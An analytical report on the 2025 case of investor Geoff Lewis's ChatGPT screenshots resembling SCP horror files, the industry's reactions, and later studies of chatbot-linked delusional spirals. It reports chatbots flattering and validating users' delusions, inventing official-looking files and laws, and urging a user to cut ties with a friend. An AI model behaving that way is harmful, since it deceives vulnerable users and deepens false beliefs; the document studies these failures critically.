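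The second post appears in *the tech bros are making themselves sick*, an issue of the internet culture newsletter Garbage Day from around 21 July. The writer had independently recognised the SCP format and thought Lewis had set off a role-play by accident. To show how ChatGPT's memory feature works, the writer described asking it to read a palm. ChatGPT drew on details from their therapy-style conversations earlier in the year. The writer argued that a user who didn't know about the feature could take this for mind-reading.

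Garbage Day also said Lewis appeared to be reading a script written by ChatGPT in the video. If so, ChatGPT would have been part of the story from 15 July, two days before the screenshots. But the only evidence is one viewer's impression of the video, and some investors talk that way without ChatGPT's help.

Cyril Zakka was a doctor and former Stanford researcher who had moved to Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting other people's AI models. He wrote that there had been an influx of "case reports" of people with signs of psychosis whose beliefs a language model had amplified. In medicine, a case report is a clinician's written account of a patient, but most of the accounts circulating that July were press stories, which are less careful about diagnosis.

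Zakka, who said he was not a psychiatrist, compared these cases to folie à deux, an old psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people. As he described it, one person forms a delusional belief during a psychotic episode and imposes it on another, who starts to believe it too. The second person often loses the belief once the two are apart.

Zakka cast the language model as "the induced non-dominant person", which takes on the user's belief and reflects it back. On this view, the delusion starts with the human rather than with ChatGPT. If separation mainly cures the second party, the analogy also implies that closing the chat window clears the delusion from the chatbot but may leave the person with it, though Zakka did not say so.

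Jeremy Howard, a digital fellow at Stanford and former professor at the University of Queensland, gave the most detailed explanation. It has four steps:

1. A model's training data contains a great deal of text in one distinctive style. Howard put the SCP site at over 30 million words, about 30 times the length of the Harry Potter series.
2. A prompt that resembles the style makes the model answer in the same style. Lewis, he thought, had "happened across certain words and phrases" that did this.
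3. The reply affects the reader. "And the tokens it produced triggered Geoff in turn," Howard wrote. He did not think this was an accident, because the authors of the stories meant them to be compelling.
4. The reader then writes another prompt in the style of the reply, which takes the model further into it. Howard called this a "self-reinforcing feedback loop".

The second step is a claim about language models that anyone with access to ChatGPT could test. The third is about Lewis's state of mind, and Howard knew no more about that than other readers of the posts did. A reader could accept his account of where the strange vocabulary came from and remain unsure whether it changed what Lewis believed.

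Howard and Zakka also differ on how the loop starts. Zakka describes a person bringing a delusion to the chatbot, whereas in Howard's account a person can be drawn into the fiction just by stumbling on the right words. Spero's emphasis on memory is compatible with both accounts, since memory would help keep the loop going however it started.

### Why his position mattered to them

Spero called the episode "an important event", saying it was the first time that "AI-induced psychosis" had affected someone "well-respected and high achieving". He could not have established from posts on X that Lewis had psychosis, that AI had caused it, or that the case was the first of its kind. Matthew Williams, a psychiatrist quoted by Garbage Day, was more careful, writing that weekend that this "may be the first high-profile case of psychosis associated with AI". He added that paranoia often involves the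 technology of its day, but that "this tech talks back and may be fueling the paranoia".

Jordi Hays, Coogan's co-host on TBPN, said a famous case had changed his mind about ChatGPT and delusions. He had not taken the New York Times reports on the subject very seriously, because he thought the paper was inclined to call social media bad whatever the evidence. Over the past week, he said, he had looked into the subject and found it "super alarming". He read out accounts from users, including one by a Reddit user who had sent ChatGPT more than 7,000 prompts in a single conversation and come to believe they had discovered a way to break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Hays said he hoped the story was not itself fiction.

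Hays then mentioned "somebody high profile in the venture community" who people believed might be suffering from ChatGPT-induced psychosis. He predicted "a huge wake up call for the industry". He never named Lewis, but there was little doubt whom he meant, since someone else in the studio had already joked that his own long conversations with an AI usually led to "non governmental systems".

Hays's explanation for the industry's sudden interest was unflattering but candid: everybody in the industry knew Lewis, whereas the Times had found its case far from the technology world. That distance was more social than geographical, since Eugene Torres, the accountant in the best-known Times story, lived in Manhattan.

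He also divided ChatGPT's uses into companionship, delegating thinking, and looking things up. He put himself and Coogan in the last group, which he thought was fairly safe. But people can believe they are looking something up when the chatbot is making up the answer. Lewis had described GPT as a tool in his pursuit of truth, and would probably have put himself in the last group too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attacked the attitude that Hays had admitted to. He wrote that ChatGPT had "eaten" Lewis, and that this was "not good news about which sort of humans ChatGPT can eat". He accepted that Lewis was probably unusually susceptible for the manager of a $2 billion fund, but still thought the case was a "small iota of bad news" about how good ChatGPT was at producing this kind of psychosis.

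Yudkowsky mainly objected to a story that he believed people were telling themselves, in which the only victims are "sufficiently low-status that AI companies should be allowed to break them". He argued that Lewis's case counts a little against this story, because there would be no such cases if wealth and professional success offered complete protection. He also plainly thought that even if they did, harming people without money or standing would be no more acceptable.

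Wilkins writes that Yudkowsky saw evidence that even wealthy elites are vulnerable, but leaves out Yudkowsky's word "small". Yudkowsky also assumed that ChatGPT had caused the episode. If Lewis's beliefs would have developed much the same without it, the case is not evidence of which people ChatGPT can harm.

### Blame for OpenAI, and its reply

Jackson Doherty, a software engineer at TipLink, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "fix your model to stop driving people insane". Doherty treated the problem as a product defect that OpenAI could fix, though he doesn't say how in the passage that Wilkins quotes.

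Wilson Hobbs, the founding engineer at Rivet, a corporate tax start-up, wrote that anyone to whom Lewis's posts looked "crazy" should imagine the "thousands of people who aren't high profile" whose thought loops a chatbot was reinforcing. He gave no source for the number. He also wrote, "People have taken their own lives due to ChatGPT." He said nobody wanted to follow that to its logical conclusion, "especially not OpenAI".

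Hobbs named no cases in the posts that Wilkins quotes. The press had already connected ChatGPT to the death of the man who believed in "Juliet", but he had a severe mental illness beforehand, so his case can't support a claim as strong as "due to". The point about obscure users does not depend on that claim. A well-known investor who posts something alarming gets millions of views and many people asking his friends to call him, while most people in the same trouble would get neither.

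Hobbs also wrote that many people needed "a lot of falsehoods to be true right now" so that they could raise more money before the boom ended. He closed with "Do not anthropomorphize the lawnmower", an old programmers' joke about the software company Oracle and its founder. A lawnmower that cuts off your hand has nothing against you, because it only mows. Hobbs could have meant ChatGPT, OpenAI or the investment boom.

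Wilkins builds on this to argue that investors' money pushes AI companies to maximise engagement at the expense of their users, and he notes the irony that Lewis was one of those investors. The argument is reasonable, but in the words Wilkins quotes, Hobbs talks about fundraising and wishful thinking and does not mention engagement.

On TBPN, Hays spread the responsibility more widely than Doherty had, saying that every lab with a chat app needed to take the problem more seriously and that he was sure they already did. Coogan called it a product failure that was "solvable with more AI". He proposed having a second model check every reply before it went out, and having the system tone down any that sounded like "the ravings of a madman". He said he probably agreed with Yudkowsky's diagnosis but not his prescription.

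Coogan also suggested making chatbot conversations more social, so that a friend could notice when somebody was going down a rabbit hole and step in. Hays cautioned that by then the user may trust the model more than the friend, and the model may well agree that the friend is wrong and suggest cutting ties. ChatGPT had given Torres roughly that advice.

When Wilkins asked OpenAI about Lewis for his first article, the company referred him to a statement it had given Futurism for earlier reporting. In it, OpenAI said it was "seeing more signs that people are forming connections or bonds with ChatGPT" and that, as AI became part of everyday life, it had to "approach these interactions with care".

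The statement was a poor fit for the question because it is about attachment, a worry people had raised about Claude's admirers the previous autumn, and doesn't mention delusions. Lewis's screenshots show no sign of affection for ChatGPT, which he was treating as an archive. A company has good reasons not to comment on a named investor's mental state, but OpenAI could have addressed false beliefs in general without discussing him.

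OpenAI had earlier told Futurism that it employed a full-time psychiatrist with forensic experience to research how ChatGPT affected people. It said it was also developing ways to measure how the model's behaviour affected people emotionally, and would use the results to improve how its models respond in "sensitive conversations". OpenAI was not responding to Lewis, and it gave no results or dates.

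### A more sceptical view

One writer on the psychology of language models, who regularly hears from people frightened by their conversations with ChatGPT, thought in late July that the coverage looked a lot like a moral panic. ChatGPT has so many users that some will have a first psychotic episode around the time they start using it by coincidence alone. (Coogan read out a figure of 160 million daily users from the research firm SemiAnalysis on TBPN that same week.) Journalists also had a story that readers enjoy, and some of the people spreading it had something to gain, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and therapists who might lose clients to a chatbot.

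The same writer still believed that sycophancy was a real fault. Models that learn from what users like will learn to agree with them, and the writer did not expect a quick patch to fix this. The two opinions are consistent, because sycophancy can be a defect even though the number of people it has driven to psychosis is unknown.

This writer also had a separate explanation for why Lewis seemed to trust the replies, which was that many users cannot tell ChatGPT's real features from its imitations of them. A model with no access to a database can still produce something that looks like a database record, and the elaborate layout may have persuaded Lewis that the record was real. The writer suggested a short notice in the app warning users that the model made up any interface or document format not on a list of official features. Unlike Coogan's second model, the notice would not depend on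 detecting whether a user sounded mad.

### How much the twelve can show

In his second article, Wilkins describes an "unprecedented outpouring of concern among high-profile individuals", but he quotes only eight people there. Yudkowsky and Howard are well known in AI, but Bouabdallah, Fischer, Doherty and Hobbs were engineers whom Wilkins introduces by listing their employers, and several of the twelve worked at small firms. The first article attributes its diagnosis to Lewis's "peers", but only Calacanis and Allred were investors.

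Wilkins chose these remarks from a podcast and a very large number of posts, and readers can't know what he left out. He had been covering chatbot-linked delusions for a magazine that had published some of the main investigations, so he would have noticed posts that fitted the pattern. His selection doesn't make the quotations wrong, but nobody can use them to estimate how many people in the industry were worried, or whether worry was more common than amusement.

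The second article's headline says industry figures were "suddenly very concerned" that AI use leads to psychotic episodes, which goes further than the article itself. Bouabdallah, Fischer and Burgess were talking about Lewis, and Howard was explaining how the screenshots came about. Only Zakka, Yudkowsky, Doherty and Hobbs made a broader claim about harm to users, and Yudkowsky's concern wasn't sudden, because he had speculated about chatbots and psychosis nine months earlier.

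The only comment on behalf of an AI laboratory in either article is a statement OpenAI had used before. Zakka worked for an AI company but posted as an individual. Few public remarks about Lewis by laboratory staff or partners at large venture funds have surfaced from those two weeks. Some may have kept quiet because they did business with him or with OpenAI, others because they thought a man in an apparent crisis did not need another stranger's opinion. Coogan said people in Silicon Valley were discussing the question "mostly in group chats", which outsiders can't read.

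Coogan also said on air that he would like to hear from people at Anthropic. Two hours later in the same broadcast, he and Hays interviewed Yash Kumar and Isa Fulford of OpenAI's technical staff about a new product, ChatGPT Agent. TBPN's summary of the interview mentions no other topic.

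## Why the concern spread that week

Wilkins noted in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* that the technology industry had said little about chatbot-linked delusions until "one of their own" posted something alarming. The phrase implies, though Wilkins didn't argue it, that people paid attention because the man in apparent trouble was an investor like them. That may be right, but other factors could also help explain why the concern spread that week. Lewis posted the evidence himself, after two months of press coverage, in a format that horror fans found hilarious, and some people in the industry had already been worried for a long time.

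The reaction was also small by the standards of that week. TBPN opened its show on 17 July with a kiss-cam clip of a chief executive at a Coldplay concert, which co-host Jordi Hays thought was getting 100 million views that day. Lewis's video took a week to reach 3 million. In AI news, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *AI #125* that the Grok story "towered over" the rest. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had called itself "MechaHitler" and now came with a flirtatious anime companion. So the burst of interest to explain was within one industry and among people who enjoy watching it.

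### Lewis's standing in the industry

If the concern spread because of Lewis's standing, people who had not worried about similar stories involving strangers should have started to care without learning much new about chatbots. Hays fits this closely. He admitted on air that he hadn't taken the earlier press reports very seriously, yet the main items he and John Coogan discussed that day were at least a month old. The New York Times reporting was from June, the Reddit thread was from about May, and a paper on self-reinforcing bias in language models by Seth Drake, an independent researcher, was from 14 April. Coogan also read out a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about the Times story a month earlier.

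An unsigned digest of the episode presents the hosts' view as a forecast that the industry's urgency "will shift" once the victim is someone investors know personally. But the hosts already knew about Lewis, as Hays's remark about an unnamed venture capitalist and the studio joke about "non governmental systems" show. Hays was explaining a reaction that had already begun, partly in himself. Had the hosts said this before hearing about Lewis, it would be impressive evidence, because the reaction would have confirmed their view within days. Hays's testimony is still useful, especially since it doesn't flatter him, but it comes from one man on one show.

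Only two of the twelve people Wilkins quoted were investors, though investors should have dominated if people respond most strongly to their own kind. Perhaps Lewis's fame mattered more than his profession, in which case a well-known surgeon or film director might have had a similar effect. Lewis's stake in OpenAI complicates that comparison, because it gave the case an irony that a film director's breakdown would not have had. Wilkins pointed out in his first article that the case could be an "immense optical problem" for the company.

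Hays and Coogan also inadvertently suggested why the industry had ignored earlier warnings. Hays said that AI safety advocates had been taking "L after L after L" (losses) all year, and that people had repeatedly laughed at Yudkowsky for about a year. Coogan thought the laughter was reasonable because predictions of escaped AIs building weapons seemed "so sci fi and so fantastical" when each new model was only a bit better at writing essays. Many in the industry had therefore learned to discount the people most likely to raise the alarm. Lewis wasn't known for raising alarms about AI, and he was vouching for ChatGPT, so his posts were very hard to dismiss as the work of someone with a grudge against it.

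### Evidence that anyone could read

Before Lewis, most of the evidence had reached the public through relatives and then reporters. In one conversation that Futurism obtained for its June investigation, which Slashdot excerpted, ChatGPT told a man it had detected evidence that the FBI was targeting him and that he could access redacted CIA files with the power of his mind. "You are not crazy," it added. This is at least as alarming as anything in Lewis's screenshots, which also involve secret files, but readers saw only a few lines and didn't learn the man's name. Lewis posted whole replies under his own name, with a prompt that anyone could type in.

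Hays thought the danger might have gone unnoticed because people were developing psychosis individually, out of public view. Coogan brought up Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Unlike ChatGPT's replies to a single user, Tay's posts were public. Within 16 hours it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

If public evidence was the main cause, the response should have picked up with the screenshots on 17 July rather than the video on 15 July. To some extent it did. Austen Allred and Max Spero both posted on 17 July, and nobody could have noticed the resemblance to the SCP Foundation's horror stories without seeing ChatGPT's replies. However, the video was probably enough to disturb Jason Calacanis and Alex Wilhelm, whose podcast may have gone out the day before the screenshots appeared. It is unclear whether TBPN's hosts had seen the screenshots,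 because their segment began about an hour into a show that starts at 11 a.m. Pacific time, and the hour at which Lewis posted them is unknown.

A bigger difficulty is that plenty of evidence was already public and had caused no comparable stir. According to the Reddit thread that Hays read from, hundreds of people were putting up websites, newsletters, code and supposed scientific papers after long sessions with a chatbot. Mowshowitz's mid-July newsletter quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who was getting a "ton of messages" from people who believed they had created artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) by prompting a model until they sensed a conscious presence. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, was getting such messages too, and remarked that the AIs in these conversations seemed less sentient than when discussing ordinary code.

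Many of these people were as open about their beliefs as Lewis was, but they were less well known and had smaller audiences. Their claims were scattered over many obscure pages, while his were all on the site where people in the technology industry talk to each other.

### Two months of press coverage

People who had read about earlier cases probably recognised this one quickly and described it in terms they had already learned. Spero was writing about "AI-induced psychosis" the same day Lewis posted the screenshots. When Wilkins heard "recursion", "mirrors" and "signals" in the video, he immediately thought of the families he and his colleagues had interviewed.

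Hays read out a list of warning words, apparently from the Reddit thread, including "recursive", "mirror" and "echoes". ChatGPT's replies to Lewis mention a recursion, an entity called Mirrorthread and a protocol called EchoMap-9. The thread was about two months old, so its author can't have drawn up the list with Lewis in mind, although "mirror" is a common word. When Hays said "recursive" on air, Coogan jokingly asked him what was going on.

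The press was also already covering ChatGPT-induced psychosis. Garbage Day had begun to hold back from covering every case, for fear of overwhelming readers. The Daily Dot opened a general article on whether ChatGPT could send people into psychosis with Lewis's video. Two years earlier, people might have seen the video only as one man's apparent breakdown, which is roughly how Calacanis and Wilhelm discussed it.

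The coverage doesn't easily explain why the concern spread when it did. The sycophancy episode, the families' accounts and the Times story were all public by mid-June, so if coverage were enough, the industry should have become worried then. The articles may have had a cumulative effect that only became strong enough in July. Hays said he had been digging into the evidence "over the last week", which, taken literally, means he started before Lewis posted anything, though people often use that phrase loosely.

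### What the joke added

Based on Know Your Meme's figures, tilehopper's SCP joke gained 29,000 likes in three days, or nearly 10,000 a day, while Spero's warning gained about 240 likes a day over five days.

The two posts had different audiences, since most SCP fans had no reason to follow the head of an AI firm. The joke could also please anyone who dislikes technology investors. Know Your Meme doesn't record how many people saw it, so the figures can't show whether readers preferred the joke or whether it simply reached far more of them. Views are available for a few of the other posts:

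| Post | Views | Likes | Views per like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allred's correction | 56,000 | 810 | about 70 |
| Spero's warning | 234,000 | 1,200 | about 195 |
| Lewis's screenshots | 4 million | 1,000 | about 4,000 |

Allred's sober reply did better by this measure than Spero's announcement of a historic first, though Spero's post reached four times as many people. None of these numbers measures concern, because a like can mean agreement, amusement or sympathy.

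The two most popular jokes are from 19 July, the day after Futurism's first article, so the SCP joke can't have started the concern. But it may well have spread the story to people who would otherwise never have heard of Lewis. One X user shared a passage from Futurism's article with the comment that ChatGPT was "regurgitating creepypastas to tech investors" (creepypastas are horror stories that circulate online). Garbage Day quoted tilehopper's joke before asking, seriously, how many people the internet had quietly driven insane. The view counts for Lewis's own posts date from about 22 July, so they include anyone who came to look because of the joke.

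### Whether it was sudden at all

Yudkowsky, David Dalrymple and others had voiced related worries months before. Ordinary technologists had been discussing the subject too, and Slashdot's item on the Futurism investigation drew 175 comments in late June. Mowshowitz's newsletter also quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who said that Grok's companion mode took the worst existing problems with emotional dependence and tried "to amplify them". Barak was criticising a competitor, and he was talking about dependence rather than delusion. Still, he was publicly discussing psychological harm from chatbots while working at a leading laboratory, at around the time Lewis posted, and nothing in his remark suggests that Lewis prompted it.

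Some of the suddenness probably comes from the way reporters worked. Wilkins collected the industry's reactions to Lewis in one article, but nobody seems to have done the same for its reactions to the Times story in June, so nobody can say how quiet the industry was then. Hays's change of mind is the best evidence that something shifted.

At least one podcast was still discussing the subject nearly four weeks after the video. *GPT Psychosis is spreading, the NYT is Super-Doxxing Zuck* (Calacanis, 2025) came out on 11 August. According to the blurb, the episode would cover whether "GPT Psychosis" was real and the warning signs that a listener's loved ones had been "ONESHOTTED", slang for losing one's mind to a single powerful influence.

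### Weighing the explanations

Most of these explanations can be true together. People could have learned what to look for from press coverage, paid attention because of Lewis's standing, and argued over his screenshots. The joke then spread the story beyond the industry. Only the claim that the concern wasn't sudden conflicts with Wilkins's account, and mainly with his headline.

Two comparisons suggest that Lewis's standing set off the reaction. The Times story had vivid evidence and a prepared audience but no famous victim, and Hays was unmoved by it. The people who wrote to Bach and published their discoveries online supplied their own evidence, as Lewis did, but they lacked his standing and drew much less attention. The comparisons are far from exact, because Lewis also claimed that a hidden system had killed 12 people, which would get attention for almost anybody with a large following.

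A count of posts could do much better. A researcher would first fix a list of accounts belonging to founders, fund partners and laboratory staff, without looking at what they had said about Lewis. The next step would be to count their posts about chatbots and delusions from April to August 2025, keeping those that mention Lewis separate. The search would need to include older wording, since people had no settled name for the problem in April. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

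| Explanation | What the count should show |
|---|---|
| Lewis's standing | A jump after 15 July, largest among investors and people connected to him, with little movement after the Times story |
| Public evidence | A jump on 17 July, mostly in posts that quote or test the screenshots |
| Press coverage | A rise after each major article from May onwards |
| The SCP joke | A second, larger wave from 19 July, mostly from accounts outside the list |
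| Earlier concern | A steady climb from spring, with no jump once posts about Lewis are set aside |

No one has published such a count. Know Your Meme usually charts search interest in a subject, which would be a rough substitute, but its entry on Lewis lists that data as unavailable. Even a count of public posts would miss the group chats Coogan mentioned.

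## Whether the feedback-loop explanation holds up

Jeremy Howard's feedback-loop explanation assumes that ChatGPT's answers follow the style of the prompt and that such answers change what a reader believes. A few users tested the first assumption in July 2025. The second is much harder to test, because nobody can ethically try to give volunteers a delusion.

### From a prompt to a case file

A language model calculates how likely each possible next token is to follow everything already in the context. The words "access level" rarely follow a question about a recipe, but they often follow an item number and the word "containment". A few such words therefore make a whole related vocabulary more likely. Each word the model writes also joins the context and changes the probabilities, so by the third line of a reply that began with a serial number, a blacked-out name is a fairly ordinary continuation.

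In an invented example, a woman notices that the lift in her building keeps stopping at the fourth floor. If she asked ChatGPT why lifts do this, it would probably tell her about faulty call buttons. Instead, she asks for the sealed incident entry on the fourth-floor anomaly. The reply has an entry number, F4-19, and the status "contained". It also gives a cause, an "observer-linked loop", because entries of this kind usually include one.

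She had never used that phrase, but her next prompt asks who set up the observer-linked loop. The context now contains two messages that treat the loop as a fact, so ChatGPT is likely to reply with the name of some organisation. A week later she starts a new conversation, and the memory feature supplies a note that she is investigating F4-19. Everything in the note goes back to a lift and her choice of the word "sealed", but to her it looks as if ChatGPT has kept a file.

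Howard thought Lewis had used the right words by accident, but the screenshots show that Lewis directly told ChatGPT to return a "logged containment entry", and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do what users ask. A request for a log entry would probably produce one even if the model had never processed any horror fiction. The SCP stories explain the details, such as the access level and the containment measures, better than they explain why ChatGPT wrote the entry.

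The arithmetic in Howard's comparison of the SCP site with Harry Potter, which Wilkins quoted, is sound. The seven novels run to roughly 1.1 million words, so 30 million words would be about 27 times as long. No independent count of the site has turned up to confirm the 30 million. Even if that figure is right, the whole site would make up only three words in every million of a 10-trillion-word training collection. Its influence probably comes from its distinctive style. Very little other writing looks like an SCP report, so a prompt that resembles one leaves the model few other styles to continue in.

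### The trials of July 2025

An X user called David RSD asked ChatGPT what was archived under "RZ-43.112-KAPPA", the entry number from Lewis's screenshots. According to Tangermann, who described the logs, ChatGPT sensibly replied that it knew of no such classification, that the format resembled military codes and fictional media, and that the entry might come from an internet hoax or a creepypasta.

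David RSD then pasted in several of Lewis's posts and one of his prompts. A few messages later, ChatGPT wrote the file it had just expressed doubt about. It gave the origin of the threat as a "Non-Institutional Semantic Actor (NISA)" and sealed the entry under a "Model Integrity Safeguard Act", which presumably doesn't exist. It also warned that attempts to replicate the material would trigger "observer logging". The phrase "non-institutional semantic actor" came from Lewis's prompt. ChatGPT added the capitals and abbreviation, which made it look like an established term.

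When David RSD started asking sceptical questions, ChatGPT withdrew the file and called it a "generated hypothetical reconstruction" rather than a record from any institution. Futurism's staff also got "containment logs" in their own tests without much trouble. One log defined Mirrorthread, the name from Lewis's screenshots, as a NISA. Tangermann does not give the staff's prompts.

ChatGPT first gave David RSD a sober answer about the bare entry number, then produced a file once he added Lewis's language to the conversation. This is good evidence for the claim about text, although he added several things at once and ChatGPT's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so it wasn't a clean experiment. The result also weakens Max Spero's emphasis on memory, because David RSD got much the same material, presumably without any of Lewis's earlier conversations in his account. Memory may still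 have helped in Lewis's case.

ChatGPT's retraction was true, but it is no better as evidence than the file, because ChatGPT wrote it in response to sceptical prompts, just as it had written the file in response to credulous ones. A user who is already convinced is also unlikely to ask sceptical questions. The trials also do not show what happened in Lewis's mind, since David RSD got ChatGPT to write the file and evidently did not believe any of it.

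### How far folie à deux fits

Cyril Zakka had compared such cases to folie à deux, with the chatbot picking up the user's delusion. Later that month, a group of psychiatrists and AI researchers developed the comparison in *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes much the same loop as Howard, but puts more weight on the chatbot's readiness to validate a user's beliefs than on its style. Two members of the group had seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at clinics in Britain, but the group acknowledges that many aspects of its proposal are speculative.

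The comparison fits in that the two parties are close and no one else is there to disagree. Someone who spends most of the day with an agreeable chatbot and sees few other people loses the check that a doubtful friend would normally provide.

The comparison to folie à deux fits less well as a diagnosis. Current diagnostic manuals no longer list folie à deux as a separate condition, and *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that an AI is not insane and that the user has not simply picked up an absurd idea from it, so the comparison "may be more figurative than accurate". This objection treats the chatbot as the source of the delusion, which is slightly unfair to Dohnány and colleagues, who describe influence in both directions and explain that a chatbot's "belief" is only their shorthand for the role it plays.

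A more basic problem is that a chatbot has no settled belief to share. David RSD got ChatGPT to retract its file by asking a few questions. But a chatbot can be surprisingly persistent within one long conversation.

### What the chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) analyzed chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of them came through a support group called the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The team defined 28 kinds of message and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label every message. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time.

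About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages and attached grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, although people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write such messages.

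The paper puts the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at over 80% in one place and over 70% in another. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, used the lower figure. The category also includes messages that restate what the user said, which ChatGPT does in all sorts of conversations. The study had no comparison group of users without delusions, so it can't show that these chats were unusually sycophantic. Jared Moore, who led the study, told Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

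One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. This resembles Howard's suggestion that Lewis had been drawn into a story.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same logs to test the loop itself. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The chatbots' messages did so 28.6% of the time and the users' 15.3%. The team then built a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional too, by an amount that fades with every turn. The influence can run along four paths:

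| Path | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and average effects are in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A user's delusional message affects the chatbot very strongly, but the effect mostly fades after a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages is weaker at first but lasts much longer, and because the messages come close together, their effects accumulate. On average, the influence of its earlier messages nearly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional.

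Mehta and colleagues found that the chatbot's consistency with itself mattered more in AI psychosis than sycophancy, the usual explanation. This makes sense because a model's earlier replies are part of the context it continues from. Once those replies have treated the observer-linked loop as real, the most natural continuation is to treat it as real again, whatever the user has just said.

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, the team removed that influence from the model, so the chatbots could only echo the users. The reduced model fitted the logs much worse. This counts against the view that the users' delusions would have unfolded the same way with any chatbot, but it does not refute it. The method shows that delusional chatbot messages help predict delusional user messages, but something else could cause both. For instance, a user who had not slept might write stranger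 messages for hours and get stranger replies throughout.

The labelling may also have exaggerated the link. The labelling model read each message together with the three before it, so a wild reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. Mehta and colleagues say they have not proved causation. *An Echo Chamber of One*, a review from August 2026, likewise says a causal relationship "has yet to be established".

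### Simulations and a worked example

Simulations avoid the ethical problem by replacing the human user with a model. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 conversations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. But the researchers had told the chatbot which of six characters to play, including one that reinforced paranoia, and a model playing a paranoid user may be far easier to sway than a person.

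*New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026), published in June 2026, reports on a paper by researchers at King's College London and a German university. Despite the headline, the paper offers a theory and does not test it. It describes an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot copies the user's way of speaking, tailors its replies to them and avoids contradicting them. Copying the user's language is close to Howard's point about style, and tailoring is close to Spero's about memory. The researchers think these features can be measured, which would make the theory easier to test than a general complaint about sycophancy.

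*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a perfectly rational user could fall into such a spiral. The paper's imaginary user updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of a belief by how many times likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody is secretly watching her office, when in fact nobody is. Each turn, the chatbot has two facts it could mention. Each fact has a 60% chance of looking suspicious if her office is being watched and a 40% chance if it isn't. A suspicious fact is therefore 1.5 times as likely if her office is being watched, so she multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time she hears one and divides them by 1.5 each time she hears a reassuring fact.

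| Suspicious replies minus reassuring ones | Odds that someone is watching | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

An impartial chatbot mentions one of the two facts at random. Since nobody is watching, 60% of its replies are reassuring, and her belief gradually moves towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot supports whichever opinion she has just voiced, and makes up a fact if it has to. The more she believes that someone is watching, the more often she says so, and the more support she gets. She goes wrong because she treats each reply as new evidence about her office, when it partly reflects what she typed.

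Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 turns at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with a completely sycophantic one. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, it happened more often than with the impartial chatbot.

Stopping the chatbot from making things up helped only partly, because a flattering chatbot can still choose which true facts to mention. In the example, when she voices her suspicion, it can mention a suspicious fact if either of the two available facts is suspicious. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. So she hears more suspicious facts than reassuring ones.

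Warning the user about sycophancy also lowered the risk but did not remove it. A warned user did worst against moderately sycophantic chatbots, because she soon noticed blatantly sycophantic ones and stopped trusting them. With both remedies combined, she found truthful flattery harder to detect than made-up claims.

The result depends on the starting point. Few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a hidden system exists. Someone who started at one in a million would need 46 more suspicious replies than reassuring ones to reach 99%. She would also rarely voice the suspicion, so a sycophantic chatbot would nearly always support her sensible view. The model is therefore better at explaining how a suspicion becomes certainty than how a bizarre idea begins. It also leaves out friends, newspapers and everything else that might have changed her mind during those 100 turns.

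### How newer chatbots respond

The main tests of chatbots examine only the machine's half of the loop, but they can show how much that half varies. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early test, psychosis-bench, which put eight models through 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, for a total of 1,536 replies. The delusion was explicit in half of the scenarios and only implied in the others. In one of the subtler conversations, described in an article from McGill University, the user tells Gemini about signals in the universe and a need to shout about them from the top of the Shard, a London skyscraper. Many of the models confirmed the delusions, though some did so much less than others.

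Most researchers run such tests through a company's API, its connection for software, rather than the chat window that ordinary people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that the two can give different results. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in the chat window. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. In the chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, a category that included flattery and reinforcing delusions. When the team repeated a test through the same API two months later, the result had reversed.

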